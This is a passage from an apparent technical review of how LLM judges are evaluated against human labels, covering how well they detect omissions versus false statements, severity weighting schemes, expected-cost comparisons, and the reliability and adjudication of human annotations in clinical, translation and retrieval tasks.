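| Planted error | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 0.85 |
| Wrong treatment | 0.77 |
| Omission of an important step | 0.62 |
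| Wrong diagnosis | 0.59 |
| Wrong dose | 0.54 |
| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 0.52 |
| Invented evidence | 0.52 |

On LiveMedBench and HealthBench's professional version, the judge also did better on omissions than on wrong doses and invented evidence, though by smaller margins. But its 0.62 for omissions is no better than the best ordinary judge's score on clinical notes. The order changed because the judge did much worse on some false statements. A clinician writing criteria can predict that a good answer should tell the patient to seek care, but can't predict which study a system will invent or which dose it will change.

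Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against search results, as SAFE does. They tested this on 380 pairs whose two versions had received the same score, excluding omissions. The check selected the planted error for verification in 88.7% of the pairs and found no support for 87.5% of the errors it selected, so it caught about 78% overall. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified that the originals were error-free, so an unknown share of these flags may be correct.

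One of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested detected omissions better than commissions, the reverse of the usual order. It extracted about 62 facts from each transcript and checked whether the note covered each one. Its coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.817 on omissions and 0.665 on commissions. Adding an invented fact doesn't remove any required facts from the note, so coverage can't detect a pure addition. An altered fact can lower coverage because it replaces the true one, which probably explains why the score on commissions was above 0.5.

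This judge was unusable with its original rule, which flagged a note if any fact was not fully covered. Real notes leave out many minor details, so the rule flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. With a threshold that flagged 10% of clean notes, the judge caught 20.9% of the omissions.

The clearest evidence that judges can recognise missing content comes from Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, a study of models that write meeting minutes. To validate their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, two annotators independently relabelled 741 of its decisions about individual facts. Each decision answered one of three questions:

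- Completeness: do the system's minutes contain this fact from the human-written minutes?
- Faithfulness: does the transcript support this fact from the system's minutes?
- Conciseness: do the human-written minutes also contain this fact from the system's minutes?

These questions correspond roughly to missing, incorrect and irrelevant content. A fact that fails the conciseness test may be true, but the person who wrote the reference minutes didn't consider it worth recording.

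| Question | Kappa between the annotators | Kappa between judge and each annotator | Judge too lenient | Judge too strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.79 | 0.76 and 0.71 | 18 | 2 |
| Faithfulness | 0.80 | 0.62 and 0.57 | 32 | 2 |
| Conciseness | 0.84 | 0.63 and 0.63 | 34 | 5 |

The last two columns show the judge's errors on facts where the annotators agreed. The judge agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other on completeness, but did clearly worse on faithfulness and conciseness. The published agreement rates imply that, where the annotators agreed, the judge was wrong on about 9% of completeness decisions, 18% of faithfulness decisions and 16% of conciseness decisions.

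Nearly all the judge's errors were lenient. On completeness, a lenient error means the judge marked a fact as present in the minutes when it was missing. So even here, most of the judge's few mistakes on completeness were missed omissions.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies gave their judges different tasks, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

| Judge | What it received | What it decided | Result on omissions | Result on other errors |
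|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight judges, Fox and colleagues | Transcript and note | One verdict per note | 0.50–0.63 paired | Commissions: 0.79–0.94 |
| Coverage judge, Fox and colleagues | Facts from the transcript, and the note | Whether each fact was covered | 0.82 paired | Commissions: 0.67 |
| Criteria judge, Farrow and colleagues | Clinicians' criteria and an answer | Whether the answer met each criterion | 0.62 paired | False or unsupported content: 0.52–0.85 |
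| Whole-answer judges, DeLucia and colleagues | Question and answer | One score per answer | AUC 0.49–0.66 | Not tested |
| Fact judge, Sood and colleagues | One fact and a text to check it against | Yes or no | Kappa 0.71–0.76 | Faithfulness: 0.57–0.62; conciseness: 0.63 |

Access to a fact list is probably the most important difference. A judge without one has to decide which facts the text should contain before checking whether they are there. The judge of meeting minutes only had to do the checking. Its high agreement with people on completeness therefore doesn't show that it could have noticed what was missing without a list.

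A list also has to contain the right facts. When DeLucia and colleagues had models write a checklist for each MedExpert question and then grade against it, AUC was 0.50 to 0.51, no better than guessing. On HealthBench, where the judges used the clinicians' own criteria, AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. The HealthBench figure is inflated because the standard came from the same criteria. The low MedExpert result still shows that breaking a question into parts doesn't help if the parts leave out what the clinician cared about. Transcript facts are easier to list because a model only has to find what someone said.

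The text that the judge searches also affects the result. In the study by Sood and colleagues, the judge checked completeness by looking for a fact in a short set of minutes, and faithfulness by looking for support in a long transcript. Searching the transcript is harder, which may explain part of the judge's lower agreement on faithfulness. It can't explain the result on conciseness, for which the judge searched the human-written minutes. But the conciseness question had an extra rule, under which a fact that only repeated another one counted as not worth recording.

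The unit of scoring matters because a single verdict on dozens of facts can hide one omission, whereas an omission changes a whole label when each fact is scored separately. The judge handled facts in batches to produce the paper's main scores, but Sood and colleagues had it rescore each fact separately for the comparison with people. The agreement figures therefore apply most directly to a judge that scores one fact at a time.

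The studies also disagree about what counts as missing. Fox and colleagues count the omission of a fact established in the transcript, even though a good note can leave some facts out. DeLucia and colleagues count only omissions that could lead a patient to an unsafe decision. Some of their judges can find gaps but can't identify which ones matter. When the judges flagged answers that clinicians considered complete, the usual reason (50% to 81% of cases, depending on the prompt) was a gap that the clinicians considered inessential.

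A fact list taken from the source helps a judge find missing content but not additions. To find false or irrelevant statements, the judge has to check each claim in the output against a source and decide whether it serves the task. Fox and colleagues therefore recommend running a separate check for unsupported content alongside a pipeline that scores coverage. Their single prompt with reasoning is a partial exception, with a paired discrimination of 0.978 on commissions and 0.670 on omissions.

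## How can serious errors be given more weight?

A clinical note that omits a patient's penicillin allergy (missing content) can lead to a dangerous prescription, while one that gives the wrong date for an old appointment (incorrect content) probably harms nobody. A developer who always treats incorrect content as worse than missing content would rank these errors in the wrong order. Many annotation schemes therefore record an error's severity, meaning how bad its consequences would be, separately from its kind. A developer can then measure how well a judge finds the serious errors, or assign a penalty to each type of mistake the judge makes.

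### Grading severity

In their study of omissions from clinical notes, Fox and colleagues graded errors as critical, supporting or peripheral. An error is critical if a competent doctor would act differently because of it, or if it removes a safeguard, such as advice to return if a headache suddenly gets worse. An error that only weakens the note as a record is supporting, and anything else is peripheral. A grader who can't decide between two grades chooses the lower one.

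Serious errors are usually a minority. In *JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and linguistic errors in text written by language models, native speakers marked an average of 2.26 errors per response, of which they rated 0.60 as high in criticality, 1.02 as medium and 0.63 as low.

Severity also differs from how hard an error is to notice, since a wrong dose is equally dangerous whether or not a reviewer would easily spot it. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a dataset for detecting critical errors in English–German translation, scores the two separately. Its risk score is 0.6 × severity + 0.4 × deviation from the source's meaning, while the other score is higher for subtle errors.

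### The weights of the MQM scheme

Translation researchers have long converted severity grades into numerical penalties. *RUBRIC-MQM* (Kim, 2025) lists the default penalties in MQM, the translation scheme described earlier, as 0 for a neutral error, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical. All categories have the same weight by default, so a major omission receives the same penalty as a major mistranslation.

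The WMT conference uses a modified version with no critical grade. A punctuation error adds only 0.1 to the penalty. The total for a sentence can't exceed 25, which is the penalty for five major errors or for text that isn't a translation, so a sixth major error adds nothing.

Researchers also convert penalties into scores differently. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a study of translation from classical languages, the score is 100 minus the total penalty, with a minimum of 0. A program calculates it from the errors that the judge lists and doesn't rely on the judge's own arithmetic. *LQM* (2026) divides the penalty by the number of words:

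score = max(0, 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words))

A 50-word translation with one major and three minor errors has a penalty of 8, so it scores 92 by the first method and 84 by the second. With a single critical error instead, it would score 75 and 50.

The relative weights also vary. The system in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) grades errors from 1 to 4 and adds up the grades, so four slight changes of wording count as much as one distortion that makes the translation unfaithful. Under the default MQM weights, 25 minor errors equal one critical error.

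Any total can hide serious errors among minor ones. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, wanted one of their tests to allow several minor errors in a passage but no major ones, so they counted a passage as faulty if its penalty was 5 or more. But five minor errors also add up to a penalty of 5. A developer who wants to know about serious errors should keep the grade of each error as well as the total.

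### Recall and precision on serious errors alone

The most direct approach is to calculate recall and precision on serious errors only. In the running example, we treat all 40 incorrect units as serious. Judge A flags 45% of them as some kind of error and Judge B flags 85%, which matters if a person reads every flagged unit. If software acts only on the label "incorrect", the relevant figure is recall on that label, which is 30% for Judge A and 75% for Judge B.

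*Beyond Prompts*, a study of LLM translation judges by researchers mostly at Yandex, reports such figures for 600 English–Russian translations. Three professional linguists marked the errors in each translation and graded each error from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as major. The researchers used two linguists' marks as the standard and scored the third linguist in the same way as the judges. Only about a fifth of the marked errors were major, so overall recall mostly measures how well a judge finds minor ones.

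| Annotator or judge | Recall, all errors | Precision, all errors | Recall, major errors | Precision, major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 46.8% | 44.3% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4, existing GEMBA-MQM prompt | 24.6% | 43.0% | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, new prompt | 51.5% | 46.2% | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, new prompt | 41.8% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 15.3% |
| Three models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 82.0% | 70.6% |

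GPT-5.4 judged translations with the existing prompt and with a short new prompt that included two examples annotated by experts. With both prompts, GPT-5.4, like the linguist, found a larger share of major errors than of all errors. With the existing prompt, it still missed more than half of the major errors. Precision is needed as well as recall. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's recall on major errors was close to the linguist's, but it reported about six major errors per translation, compared with the linguist's one.

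In this table, a major error counts as found even if the judge graded it as trivial. When the researchers ignored everything a judge had graded below 3, GPT-5.4's recall with the new prompt fell from 74.7% to 61.3%. The linguist's recall fell from 65.3% to 54.0%, so experts also find errors that they grade much lower than their colleagues do.

Other judges have overstated severity. Kim gave GPT-4o translations with the errors already marked and asked it only for each error's type and severity. The set was designed to be balanced, but with the GEMBA-MQM prompt GPT-4o called 64% of the errors major and 19% minor. Asking for a score out of 100, with a written description of the scale, raised its precision on "major" from 62% to 76%. The two studies used different models and tasks, and a model that knows a passage contains an error may be more likely to call it serious. Developers can only tell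 whether a judge overstates or understates severity by checking its grades against people's.

*Beyond Prompts* pools the errors from all the translations because averaging by passage can overstate the recall of a judge that misses many errors. The problem can be worse for serious errors, since many passages have none. Suppose 60 of 100 passages have no serious error and the scorer counts recall on them as 100%. A judge that never finds a serious error would then have an average recall of 60%.

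### A strict panel that rarely missed major errors

Agreement across all labels can also understate how well a judge detects serious errors. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, studied English translations of Buddhist scriptures written in Pali. A panel of three language models labelled each translation valid, minor error or major error by majority vote. A major error could be of any kind, including omitted essential content, reversed meaning or an unsupported addition. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations independently of the panel.

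The panel agreed with Metzger on 72.4% of them, with an unweighted kappa of 0.56. The published counts are enough to reconstruct the whole confusion matrix:

| Metzger's label | Panel: valid | Panel: minor | Panel: major | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 208 | 96 | 6 | 310 |
| Minor | 4 | 69 | 26 | 99 |
| Major | 1 | 5 | 85 | 91 |
| Total | 213 | 170 | 117 | 500 |

The panel labelled 85 of the 91 major errors as major (93.4% recall), and 85 of its 117 major-error labels were correct (72.6% precision). Of the 138 disagreements, 96 were valid translations that the panel called minor errors. The panel accepted only one translation with a major error as valid. It would therefore be much more useful to someone who cares mainly about major errors than its overall agreement suggests.

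But the recall figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because Metzger deliberately added difficult and risky cases to the sample. At least 180 of the 500 translations were chosen partly because the panel had already found an error in them. The panel called 43% of the sample valid, compared with an estimated 88% of the full collection. Major errors that the panel accepts are therefore underrepresented, as they are when people check mostly flagged units.

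We can make a rough correction by weighting each of the panel's labels by its estimated share of the full collection: 87.8% valid, 9.3% minor and 2.9% major. Recall on major errors then falls to about 75%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on the one major error that the panel accepted. If the panel had accepted none, the estimate would be 89%, and if it had accepted two, 66%. We also assume that the sampled translations are typical of others with the same panel label, which they may not be.

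### Expected cost

Serious-error recall ignores everything else a judge does. To include all its mistakes, we can assign a cost to each cell of the confusion matrix:

expected cost per unit = sum over all cells of (share of units in the cell × cost of that cell)

In the running example, suppose the judge receives 10 penalty points for accepting an incorrect unit as correct, 3 for accepting a missing one and 1 for accepting an irrelevant one. It also receives 1 point for a false alarm or a wrong error label, and none for agreement. The table gives the total penalty for 1,000 units.

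| Mistake | Cost of each | Judge A | Judge B | Always "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect unit accepted | 10 | 22 × 10 = 220 | 6 × 10 = 60 | 40 × 10 = 400 |
| Missing unit accepted | 3 | 60 × 3 = 180 | 40 × 3 = 120 | 100 × 3 = 300 |
| Irrelevant unit accepted | 1 | 24 | 18 | 60 |
| False alarm | 1 | 32 | 96 | 0 |
| Wrong error label | 1 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | | 469 | 310 | 760 |

Judge B has a much lower weighted error total, although it is less accurate and raises three times as many false alarms. To see how much this depends on giving accepted false statements a weight of 10, we can replace that weight with c. Judge A's total is then 249 + 22c and Judge B's is 250 + 6c. Judge A has the lower total only if c is below 1/16, and few developers would believe that accepting a false statement does less than a sixteenth of the harm of a false alarm.

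The result is more sensitive to the other penalties. If the penalty for accepting a missing unit is 1 instead of 3, Judge A has the lower overall penalty once c falls below about 2.6. If we keep the original penalties but raise the one for a false alarm, Judge A has the lower overall penalty once that exceeds about 3.5. A false alarm could warrant such a penalty if every flag delays a patient's treatment or takes up an expert's time. The developer should therefore estimate the penalty for false alarms as carefully as the penalty for missed errors.

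Expected cost also depends on how common errors are. If the judges flag each kind of unit at the same rate as before and the mix of errors stays the same, Judge A has the lower expected cost when fewer than about 6.7% of units are faulty, because most of the cost then comes from false alarms. Below about 2.4%, accepting every unit without a judge has the lowest expected cost. Balanced accuracy would not show this, because it doesn't change with the share of faulty units.

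The table gives every unit with the same label the same weight, even if some are more serious. Suppose 10 of the 100 missing units are as serious as an omitted allergy, so accepting one adds 10 to a judge's total. If each judge accepts these as often as other missing units, Judge A's total rises to 511 and Judge B's to 338. But a judge may notice serious omissions more often. The best of the ordinary judges Fox and colleagues tested had a paired discrimination of 0.68 when the missing fact was critical and 0.57 when it was peripheral.

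### Weighted kappa

The same costs can go into a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed cost / cost expected by chance

As in unweighted kappa, the chance baseline is a judge that labels at random with the same label frequencies. Its expected penalty is 781 with Judge A's frequencies and 799 with Judge B's. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the observed penalty divided by the expected penalty, which gives 1 − 469/781 = 0.40 for Judge A and 1 − 310/799 = 0.61 for Judge B. Their unweighted kappas were much closer, at 0.48 and 0.52.

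Severity grades have a natural order, so analysts often weight each disagreement by the distance between the grades. With linear weights, confusing valid with minor counts as 1 and confusing valid with major counts as 2. With quadratic weights, they count as 1 and 4. On Metzger's 500 translations, kappa is 0.56 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic weights, because nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring grades. A paper that reports a weighted kappa therefore has to state the weights. The labels missing, incorrect and irrelevant have no such order, so analysts have to set a weight explicitly for each pair.

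Linear and quadratic weights also penalize errors equally in both directions, so accepting a translation with a major error counts as much as marking a valid translation as having one. A cost matrix like the one in the running example can give these mistakes different penalties.

Even with the right penalties for each error, weighted kappa can favour the judge with the higher total penalty. Suppose 95% of units are correct, 2% missing, 2% irrelevant and 1% incorrect. The total penalty is 140 for Judge A and 163 for Judge B, but weighted kappa is 0.39 for Judge A and 0.45 for Judge B. Judge B uses the error labels more often, so the random judge it is compared with raises more false alarms and has a higher penalty, which makes Judge B look better.

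A developer choosing between judges should use the expected cost itself. To put it on a scale where 0 means no benefit and 1 means no mistakes, we can compare every judge with the same baseline, the one that accepts everything:

saving = (cost of accepting everything − cost of the judge) / cost of accepting everything

In the running example, Judge A saves 38% and Judge B saves 59%. When 95% of the units are correct, Judge A saves 22% and Judge B saves 9%, so this measure ranks the judges in the same order as their costs.

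### Who should set the costs?

People who understand what happens after an error should set the weights. For clinical notes, that means clinicians, and preferably also someone who knows how much time the reviewers have. The judge's developer can calculate the result but has an interest in which judge wins. Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the results, as Menzner and Leidner advise for choosing an agreement coefficient. Publishing the confusion matrix lets readers with other priorities apply their own weights.

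People may find it hard to say how many false alarms are as bad as one accepted falsehood. Garland and Berger describe two easier questions for systems that score translations: how many faulty passages will remain if reviewers can read only a certain share, and how much must they read to keep that number below a limit? Both calculations assume that reviewers correct every error in what they read.

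In an example with ten passages, six of them faulty, Garland and Berger sort the passages from worst score to best. Reading the worst three leaves four faulty passages unread, reading six leaves three, and reading eight leaves one. The developer can choose among these options without putting a number on how bad an error is.

The same approach works for the running example. If reviewers can read only 150 of every 1,000 units, Judge A is the only option, because it flags 126 and Judge B flags 232. Reviewers would then never see 22 of the 40 false statements. If no more than 10 false statements may be missed, only Judge B is acceptable, because it misses 6.

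When people can read only a fixed share of the translations, recall depends on how many serious errors there are. Metzger also had language models score translations without showing them a human translation. In a sample of 3,000, the riskiest 10% by these scores contained 81.6% of the major errors identified by the panel. In the 500 translations that Metzger labelled, the riskiest 10% contained only 47.3%. But that 10% was just 50 translations, and there were 91 major errors, so even perfect scores would have found only 55% of them.

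### Are severity grades stable enough to use?

All these measures depend on severity grades, and graders may not agree on them. Fox and colleagues had two successive versions of one model grade 171 matched items without written criteria. The two versions agreed on 66% of the items, but kappa was only 0.18. The disagreement was mostly in one direction. One version graded 52 items as supporting, and the other graded 37 of those as critical.

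With the written rubric, two models from different families graded 683 items with a kappa of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.73). Without it, the confidence interval was 0.04 to 0.31. The graders and the items also changed, so the rubric can't be credited with the whole difference. But kappa with the rubric was still 0.50 to 0.56 when Fox and colleagues returned to the original, harder method of matching items, so the rubric probably helped a lot.

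A rubric can also change how many items a model grades as critical. One model graded 64% of 472 items as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. Agreement between models doesn't show which share is right. In a related study, two clinicians compared their own grades with the rubric-based ones on 32 findings in total. The grades matched on 25 findings and were one grade apart on the other 7. One clinician's grades tended to be lower than the rubric-based ones and the other's higher, so these small samples don't show whether the rubric is too strict or too lenient.

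A developer can check whether such disagreements would change the choice of judge. Suppose half of the incorrect units in the running example deserve a lower grade, so that accepting one adds 3 to a judge's total instead of 10. If each judge accepts both halves equally often, Judge A's total falls from 469 to 392 and Judge B's from 310 to 289. Judge B's total is still lower, so the developer can choose it without settling every disputed grade. The totals are less certain, and a developer who needs them for a budget or a safety limit would need more reliable grades.

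## How far can the human labels be trusted as the standard?

If an annotator accepts a false statement and a judge flags it, the disagreement counts as the judge's mistake. All the measures described so far have this weakness. Human mistakes limit how well even a perfect judge can score, and the limit can be much lower for a rare type of error than for the labels as a whole.

### How annotators' mistakes limit a judge's score

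Suppose annotators label each unit "faulty" or "fine", each annotator is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right (81% of units) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 82%. A judge that was always right would agree with either annotator on 90% of units, and with the majority vote of three annotators on about 97%.

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. The real limit is the accuracy of the human labels, which a developer can't observe directly. Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of that accuracy, but only if they make different mistakes. If two annotators overlook the same omissions, they still agree on those cases, and a judge that finds the omissions scores worse than one that also overlooks them.

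Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, measured 54 judges against agreement among people. Three experts compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it as wrong, partly right or right. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Five judges had a higher average kappa with the experts, but the highest was 0.813, only 0.012 above the experts' own. Han and colleagues call four of the judges "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than people or oversimplify hard cases. The calculation above suggests a simpler explanation, that these judges may make fewer random slips than a person does.

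### Agreement has to be measured for each label

In the running example, people labelled 40 units incorrect and 800 correct. Suppose 10 of the 40 are actually correct and 20 of the 800 are actually incorrect. A perfect judge would disagree with people on only 30 of the 1,000 units, so its measured accuracy would be 97%. But it would label 50 units incorrect, and people would agree on only 30 of them. Its measured precision on "incorrect" would be 60% and its recall 75%, the same as Judge B's.

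Real annotators can differ much more than this. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Pairs of annotators who read the same section of an answer agreed 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.15. Of 13,217 pairs of labels, both annotators marked an error in 313 and only one did in 2,045. So when one annotator marked an error, the other did too only 23% of the time.

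A judge with an F1 of 0.23 on errors would match one of these annotators about as well as another annotator does. A developer who didn't know the human F1 on errors would probably reject that judge. If the developer knew only the overall human figure of 85%, they might accept a judge that finds no errors, because the annotators marked errors in just 10% of their labels.

### What reviewers find when they check human labels

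Low agreement shows that some labels must be wrong or debatable, but not which ones. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) therefore reviewed the labels directly in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. They had paid crowd workers, all of whom had passed a qualification task, to mark errors in short texts that language models had written from weather, mobile phone and football data. The researchers reviewed 108 marks and judged 49 correct (45.3%), 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect. In another 17, the worker had found a real problem but given it the wrong category, and the researchers could not decide on the remaining 7.

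A judge that found every real error in these texts and categorised it correctly would have a recall of at most 49% under hard matching, which requires the same error type, because it could match at most the 53 correct and partly correct marks. Language models' marks were about as good as the crowd workers', with 49.5% correct in a sample that also included a second task. But the models' correct marks had only 24% of their characters in common with human marks of the same category, so scoring the models against people would have counted many valid marks as false alarms.

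Seven of the researchers split the review and checked each mark only once, so the percentages are approximate. They reviewed only what the workers had marked, so they couldn't measure how many errors the workers overlooked.

Missing content is the main problem in reference texts written by experts. Before building their test of clinical judges, Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Including minor discrepancies, the PriMock57 notes had 1,030, of which 345 were critical. Missing facts accounted for 574 (56%) of the 1,030. Errors were the next most common kind, followed by doctors' tentative opinions recorded as firm diagnoses.

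Some of these gaps would be acceptable in an ordinary clinical note, but they matter when a developer uses the note as the list of required facts. If the reference note and an AI-written note both omit an allergy, nobody counts the omission. If only the reference omits it, the allergy in the AI-written note looks like an unsupported or irrelevant addition. Even after Fox and colleagues repaired the notes, 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check.

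### Adjudication finds more errors but not a final answer

Researchers often deal with unreliable labels through adjudication, in which another person reviews the disputed cases. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections of the medical answers to both medical experts and professional fact-checkers. The annotators had disagreed on 402, and an LLM judge built on GPT-5 had alone flagged another 389. Most of the remaining 43 had errors that the researchers had tried to introduce through the prompts and that neither the annotators nor the judge had found.

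The medical experts found an error in 703 of the 834 sections (84%). The judge had flagged 530 of those 703, or 75%. The original annotators had caught only about 17% on average. When an annotator and an expert disagreed, the annotator had usually accepted something the expert considered wrong.

This comparison favours the judge, since nearly half of the sections were in the pool only because the judge had flagged them. The adjudicators also read the annotators' and the judge's comments during their review, which may have influenced them. Still, the judge's correct flags would have counted as false alarms if Cecil and Freedman had used only the original labels.

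The adjudicators often disagreed too. Two medical experts reviewed 114 of the sections and agreed on 81%, with an alpha of only 0.05. Two fact-checkers reviewed 203 and agreed on 67%. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat adjudication as further evidence, not the final truth. A developer who can afford a second opinion should have at least some units adjudicated twice, to learn how much the new standard depends on the reviewer.

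### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tested whether a few careless or unusually strict annotators caused most disagreements, in which case a developer could replace them. They used 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each judgement, a physician decided whether a chatbot's answer met one criterion, and most cases have two judgements.

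The physicians agreed on 77.5% of the 29,511 cases. Someone who always answered "met" would agree with a physician about as often, because the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the labels by source. Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained 2.4% of it and differences between criteria explained 15.8%, which left 81.8% for the individual cases. That 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between good and bad answers that the physicians agreed about. We can estimate from how often pairs of physicians disagreed that about 60% of the total variation was between physicians grading the same case. Strictness explains very little of this disagreement, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

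Unclear questions explain more of the disagreement among physicians. In a subset of 8,526 cases, other physicians had recorded whether the conversation was uncertain and why. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. If physicians split on 15% of clear cases, they would split on about 31% of these unclear ones. When medical knowledge was uncertain but the conversation was clear, the odds were no higher than usual.

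Giving annotators more context may therefore help more than recruiting different annotators. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would remain. The disagreement rate also varied with what the criterion tested. It was highest, at 30% of cases, when physicians judged whether an answer appropriately sought missing context, and lowest, at 19%, when they judged whether it expressed the right amount of uncertainty. Disagreement is also hard to predict for individual cases. A model that used features such as answer length and criterion wording had an AUC of only 0.58, little better than chance.

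### The alternative annotator test

When no single set of labels can serve as the truth, a developer can ask whether the judge fits in with a group of annotators as well as one of its members does. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues does this with at least three annotators, who typically label 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators whose label the judge matches, and the same share for the excluded annotator.
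2. Count the items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the excluded annotator's, and the items on which the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both. Divide each count by the number of items.
3. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's result, because human labels cost more. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's result is significantly higher than what remains.
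4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 items the judge and the excluded annotator tie on 80, the judge agrees better with the other annotators on 8, and the excluded annotator does so on 12. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 0.88 and the annotator 0.92. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to score above 0.72, and its lead over that threshold is significant (p < 0.001). With an allowance of 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.82 and the lead is no longer significant (p = 0.09). The same judge could replace an expert but not a crowd worker.

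The allowance is larger for experts because their time is expensive. But developers usually hire experts when mistakes matter most, so they may want a smaller allowance in those cases. Passing also doesn't show that the judge is better than a person. With the allowance, this judge counted as beating an annotator even though it did slightly worse.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed the test, but the results varied with what the annotators were rating. On summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for factual consistency and fluency. On emotional support for young people, every model passed for sensitivity, but completeness was among the harder aspects. A developer with several error labels should therefore run the test on each label separately. Rare labels require a larger or enriched sample, along with the inverse-frequency weighting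 described earlier.

When annotators disagree a lot, a judge is less likely to pass, because chance has a large effect on who matches the others best. Calderon and colleagues consider this useful, because a failed test can alert a developer to unclear guidelines or unsuitable annotators. A judge also gains no credit for noticing what the group overlooks. They prove that, for discrete labels, the best judge under their scoring always gives the majority label. In the medical answers studied by Cecil and Freedman, most annotators missed errors that experts later confirmed, so such a judge would have missed them too.

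### Letting raters choose every acceptable label

Some disagreements arise because the form lets annotators choose only one label. One annotator may label the clinical note with the wrong allergy "missing" and another "incorrect", even though both noticed both errors. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) proposes replacing this forced choice with a "response set", which contains every label the annotator considers reasonable.

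Suppose ten raters label the allergy note. If they must choose one label, six choose "missing" and four choose "incorrect". If they can choose several, nine choose "missing" and eight choose "incorrect". The table shows four ways to turn these ratings into a standard.

| Raters' task | Standard | Missing | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Most common label | Yes | No |
| One label | Share of raters | 0.6 | 0.4 |
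| Every reasonable label | Labels selected by at least half | Yes | Yes |
| Every reasonable label | Share of raters | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A judge that answers "incorrect" is wrong by the first standard and right by the third. The second standard preserves the split but makes the raters look divided when nearly all of them accepted both labels. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can't recover the response sets from forced choices alone, even if raters make no mistakes, unless every possible set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

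A rater whose response set contains both "missing" and "incorrect" may mean that the note has both errors, or that it has one error which either label could describe. A judge that reports only one error has overlooked an error in the first case but not in the second. The form should therefore ask separately which errors are present and which labels would be acceptable for each one.

The choice of standard can change which judge a developer selects. Guerdan and colleagues compared five judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Each rater had to pick a single label, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet always ranked first on agreement with the most common label, and it was the best choice as long as the assumed share was 20% or less. At 30%, Claude's decisions to allow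 or block a comment matched people's on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small's matched on 84%. The paper reports this relative difference as a 34% loss.

That result depends heavily on the assumed share. As the share went from 0% to 40%, Mistral Small's agreement with people rose from 6% to 100%, although the judge itself did not change. The study shows that forced choices can lead developers to choose the wrong judge, but not how often this happens. A developer can find out by asking raters for response sets on a small sample. Collecting more ratings per item also helps. In simulations, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items, and going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested.

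### Showing annotators the judge's labels

Letting annotators edit the judge's labels instead of starting from scratch can save developers time, but it changes the standard. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) studied both procedures at the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual evaluation of search systems. Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology read a sentence from an AI-written answer and the passage it cited, then decided whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all. GPT-4o labelled the same pairs.

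Assessors who labelled from scratch agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 pairs. Those who saw GPT-4o's label first agreed on 72.1% of 4,165 pairs. The published tables imply that kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.57. They also show how often the assessors chose the same label as GPT-4o:

| GPT-4o's label | Assessors labelled from scratch | Assessors saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
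| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

The increase was largest for "partial support", the least clear-cut label and the closest to "missing" or "incomplete" in other schemes. Assessors still rejected some clear mistakes. The share of pairs that GPT-4o labelled "full support" and the assessor labelled "no support" hardly changed, at 5.9% when assessors worked from scratch and 6.3% when they edited.

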